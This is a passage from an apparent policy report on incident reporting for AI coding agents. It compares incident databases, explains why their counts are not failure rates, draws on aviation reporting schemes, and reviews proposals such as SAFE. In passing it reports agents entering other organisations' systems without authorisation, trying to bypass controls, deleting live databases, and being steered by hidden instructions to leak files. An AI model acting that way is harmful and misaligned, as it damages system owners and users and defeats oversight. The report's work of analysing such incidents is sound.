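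False alarms may be the hardest problem. In Anthropic's wider search, an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for closer review, and the second stage found only the four incidents the company already knew about. Most of the flags were presumably harmless internet addresses, so requiring companies to report every suspicious session would overwhelm the regulator. Serious flags were rarer in GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks, at 0.063%, but at that rate ten million tasks a month would still produce about 6,300 reports.

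These objections count against reporting every near miss, but not against telling the owner when an agent has entered someone else's system. It would make sense to require a private notice in every such case, with no minimum loss, so that the owner can close the hole, change passwords and check for damage. Large developers and vendors could also send a regulator a confidential quarterly summary of serious near misses, such as those that scored 7 or more on Anthropic's harm scale and that only one safeguard stopped.

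Under those rules, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia promptly. It would also have had to include its agents' failed attempts to bypass controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in the summary, if they were serious enough. The music-lesson company would not have had to make an additional report. It is uncertain whether regulators would use the summaries well enough to justify the work. The main evidence that shared reports prevent harm is still Anthropic's search in July, which began only because another company's failure had become public.

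## Public incident databases and what their counts mean

Few laws require anyone to report a coding agent's mistake, so outsiders learn about most failures from the press, researchers and the companies involved. Three public databases collect these accounts. People can use the databases to find cases and design tests, but not to calculate how often agents fail.

### How an event gets into each database

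Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), by the database's founder, put the total at 6,173 reports in May 2026. A report is a source document, such as a news article, and one incident can have dozens. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to create an incident record only for a specific event in which the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI system. Editors record what sources allege without ruling on whether it is true.

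The database accepts near misses only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The malicious code that a human maintainer rejected during the UK institute's July exercise could qualify. A deletion that Claude Code's own check blocked usually would not, so most of the near misses that companies log will never appear in it.

The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to a September 2025 copy of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A model then compares each new summary with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a failure whose details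 emerge slowly could be counted twice.

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and other databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They required each record to have a source they could open and an exact supporting quotation, and they set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

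| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | An event, with one or more reports | A group of news articles about an event | An event, a campaign or a vulnerability |
| Who merges duplicates | Editors | A language model | A human curator |
| Main fields | Developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | Harm type, severity, industry, country | Causal role, autonomy, route to disclosure, realised harm |
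| Checking | Editors compare the entry with its sources | Language models classify it, and the OECD does not verify the news | A second person reviews the curator's labels |

These differences make the totals impossible to compare. If a researcher shows that a hidden instruction can make an agent leak files, but nobody is harmed, the registry can include the demonstration as a record. The AI Incident Database would normally file it as an "issue", outside its incident count. The OECD's monitor would list it as a hazard at most, and only if the press covered it.

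### What the registry's 487 records contain

Kumar and colleagues label what part the AI system played, and separately whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

| Causal role | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on its output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

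The Replit deletion counts as realised harm because a customer temporarily lost data. The malicious email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data counts only as a demonstrated weakness because no source documented harm to a customer.

The paper's main figures cover the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share depends on who publishes, so it does not measure how often agent failures cause harm. Across all 487 records, 285 came from researchers or vendors disclosing a weakness, and only 5 of those involved realised harm. The other 202 came from real attacks or failures, and 179 of those involved harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that site, the share would have been 31%.

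The registry also holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all hide an attacker's instruction in the data a tool returns. An agent that deletes a live database on its own initiative could therefore get a perfect score on InjecAgent. This is a good reason not to rely on attack tests alone, but they examined only one benchmark, and several of the tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Ji and colleagues do cover agents that overstep without an attacker. Only 38 of the 92 failures involve a generative system that acted, and most of the others appear to involve physical machines, so the 92 are less relevant to coding agents than they seem.

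One curator assigned or settled the original labels. A second reviewer checked every record but could see those labels, which makes agreement more likely. The paper therefore reports no measure of independent agreement between reviewers. It marks the causal role as debatable in 113 records.

All five authors list the software company Anaconda as their affiliation, and they disclose that it sells agent-security products. Anaconda therefore benefits if customers worry about agents. But the paper repeatedly warns against reading its counts as measures of risk, which makes it more credible than a vendor's headline percentage.

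### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. The table splits the records by how they became public.

| Autonomy shown in the event | All records with harm | Real attacks and failures with harm | Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
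| A person approves key actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most real attacks and failures caused harm and almost no demonstrations did. The overall share of records involving harm rises with autonomy mainly because real events make up 8% of the records for assistants and 56% of those for fully autonomous agents. Security researchers may prefer to test widely used assistants, while an autonomous agent may attract attention only after something goes wrong. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each level had the same mix of routes to disclosure, the shares involving harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

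The figures don't show that autonomy is safe either. If an engineer refuses a dangerous command at an approval prompt, there is usually no incident to publish, so the registry would not include the harm that the approval step prevented. Measuring the effect of autonomy would require comparing similar agents doing the same work at different levels of autonomy, and counting every session.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

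The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents recorded

Suppose agents run 10 million sessions in a year, one in 100,000 causes an incident, and 5% of incidents reach a database. The database gains 5 entries. The next year, agents run 30 million sessions, the risk per session halves, and a famous case makes reporters more alert, so 10% of incidents reach the database. The database then gains 15 entries, three times as many, even though the risk per session fell by half.

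None of the three databases records how many sessions were run, and nobody knows what share of incidents go unrecorded. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. California officials said even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Companies that search their logs and publish the incidents they find will therefore look worse than companies that never search.

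Press attention also distorts the counts. The AI Incident Database lists 29 reports about a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 and 3 about the PocketOS deletion, which stranded car rental customers. Counting incidents instead of reports helps, but an event that no journalist or researcher covers may have no entry.

The talk *AI incidents analysis and trends* divides the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor by the number of AI-related news events the monitor detects. The number of incidents is rising, but their share of AI news is stable. Dividing this way corrects for growing coverage of AI but not for growing use, so the stable share doesn't show whether agents have become safer.

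McGregor suggests comparing harm with exposure by checking whether each is rising or falling, much as road safety experts count crashes per mile travelled. If harm falls while use grows, the technology has become safer per use. If both rise, as may well be the case for coding agents, judging safety per use requires measuring how much each has risen.

### One deletion in two databases

PocketOS appears in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, but the entries differ enough to affect a count.

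| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 April 2026 | 27 April, in the entry's web address |
| Wording | "Reportedly deleted" | States the deletion as fact |
| Recovery | Railway helped recover data | Not mentioned |
| Category | "AI agent systems" and "enterprise AI systems" | Real estate, and IT infrastructure and hosting |

A search of the AI Incident Database for the tag "AI coding assistants" would miss the PocketOS case, although the editors' guide provides that tag for tools like Cursor. The OECD's model probably labelled the case "real estate" because its summary describes PocketOS as a "rental management platform" and doesn't mention cars. According to the 2025 description of the OECD's method, a model writes the summary when the entry is added. The entry may therefore omit the recovery because Crane announced it only on 27 April.

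The two entries describe one event, so adding the databases together would count it twice.

### What aviation does differently

Aviation has exposure figures, such as passenger miles, that AI lacks. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The United States also runs separate aviation reporting schemes for serious events and everyday mistakes.

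| | Mandatory notice | Voluntary report |
|---|---|---|
| What people report | Accidents and a list of serious incidents | Hazards, mistakes and near misses |
| Who reports | The aircraft's operator | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew |
| Who receives it | The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates | NASA, which does not regulate airlines |
| Identities | Investigators know who was involved | NASA removes names and identifying details |
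| Protection | Courts cannot use the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages | The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes |

Even in aviation, voluntary reports do not provide a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using reports from its scheme to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

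The same two schemes could work for coding agents, as long as near-miss reports went to a body that neither regulates nor competes with the companies. Removing identities would be harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might make the same mistake. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a detailed account of an agent's behaviour could reveal which company was responsible.

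The protection would also have to change. A pilot mainly needs to know that they won't lose their licence for filing a report, whereas an AI company may fear that a customer will use its report in court. McGregor calls this conflict between safety data and product liability a political obstacle to collecting accident reports. Engineers who report their own company's agent would also need protection from their employer.

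Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, but a model may be replaced within months, so a lesson about one model's behavior can quickly become outdated. Lessons about access tokens with broad permissions and missing backups should last longer. Developers could supply the missing exposure figures now by publishing the number of sessions and tool calls for each kind of work, since their systems already process them.

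### Confidential sharing among AI developers

As of December 2026, no confidential channel dedicated to agent failures appears to be operating across the major AI developers. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the most detailed proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), as a draft on 4 August. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat wrote the first version and cited NASA's scheme as an example.

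According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an agent that enters an outside system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also report certain near misses. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and describe their repairs within 90 days. Members would still have to report an incident if the model had treated its target as simulated.

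These triggers would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins but might not cover the Replit deletion, in which an agent damaged its own user's data with access it already had. SAFE also has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that disclose a failure. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the draft had met very little pushback, but companies will find it much harder to hand over a damaging trace than to agree with a draft.

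Another weakness is that the alliance behind SAFE did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, as Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October. Without them, the exchange would lack evidence from the companies whose agents caused the best-known break-ins. Alliance members have helped build testing tools, which Nvidia launched in December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. But there is no public sign that SAFE has begun receiving reports.

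OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that they use the forum to detect competitors who extract their models' outputs to train imitations. This shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information, but in this case they share an outside opponent, whereas a report about an agent's failure would expose the company that sent it.

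Other plans are less advanced. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister suggested that interested countries start a small reporting pilot with common incident categories (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

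Researchers had proposed much of this earlier. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith and a central body to pass reports to the right companies. GovAI now recommends that governments test safe harbours for companies and make near-miss reports mandatory. A sensible safe harbour, modelled on aviation, would protect a prompt report of an honest mistake but would not excuse serious harm or deliberate violations.
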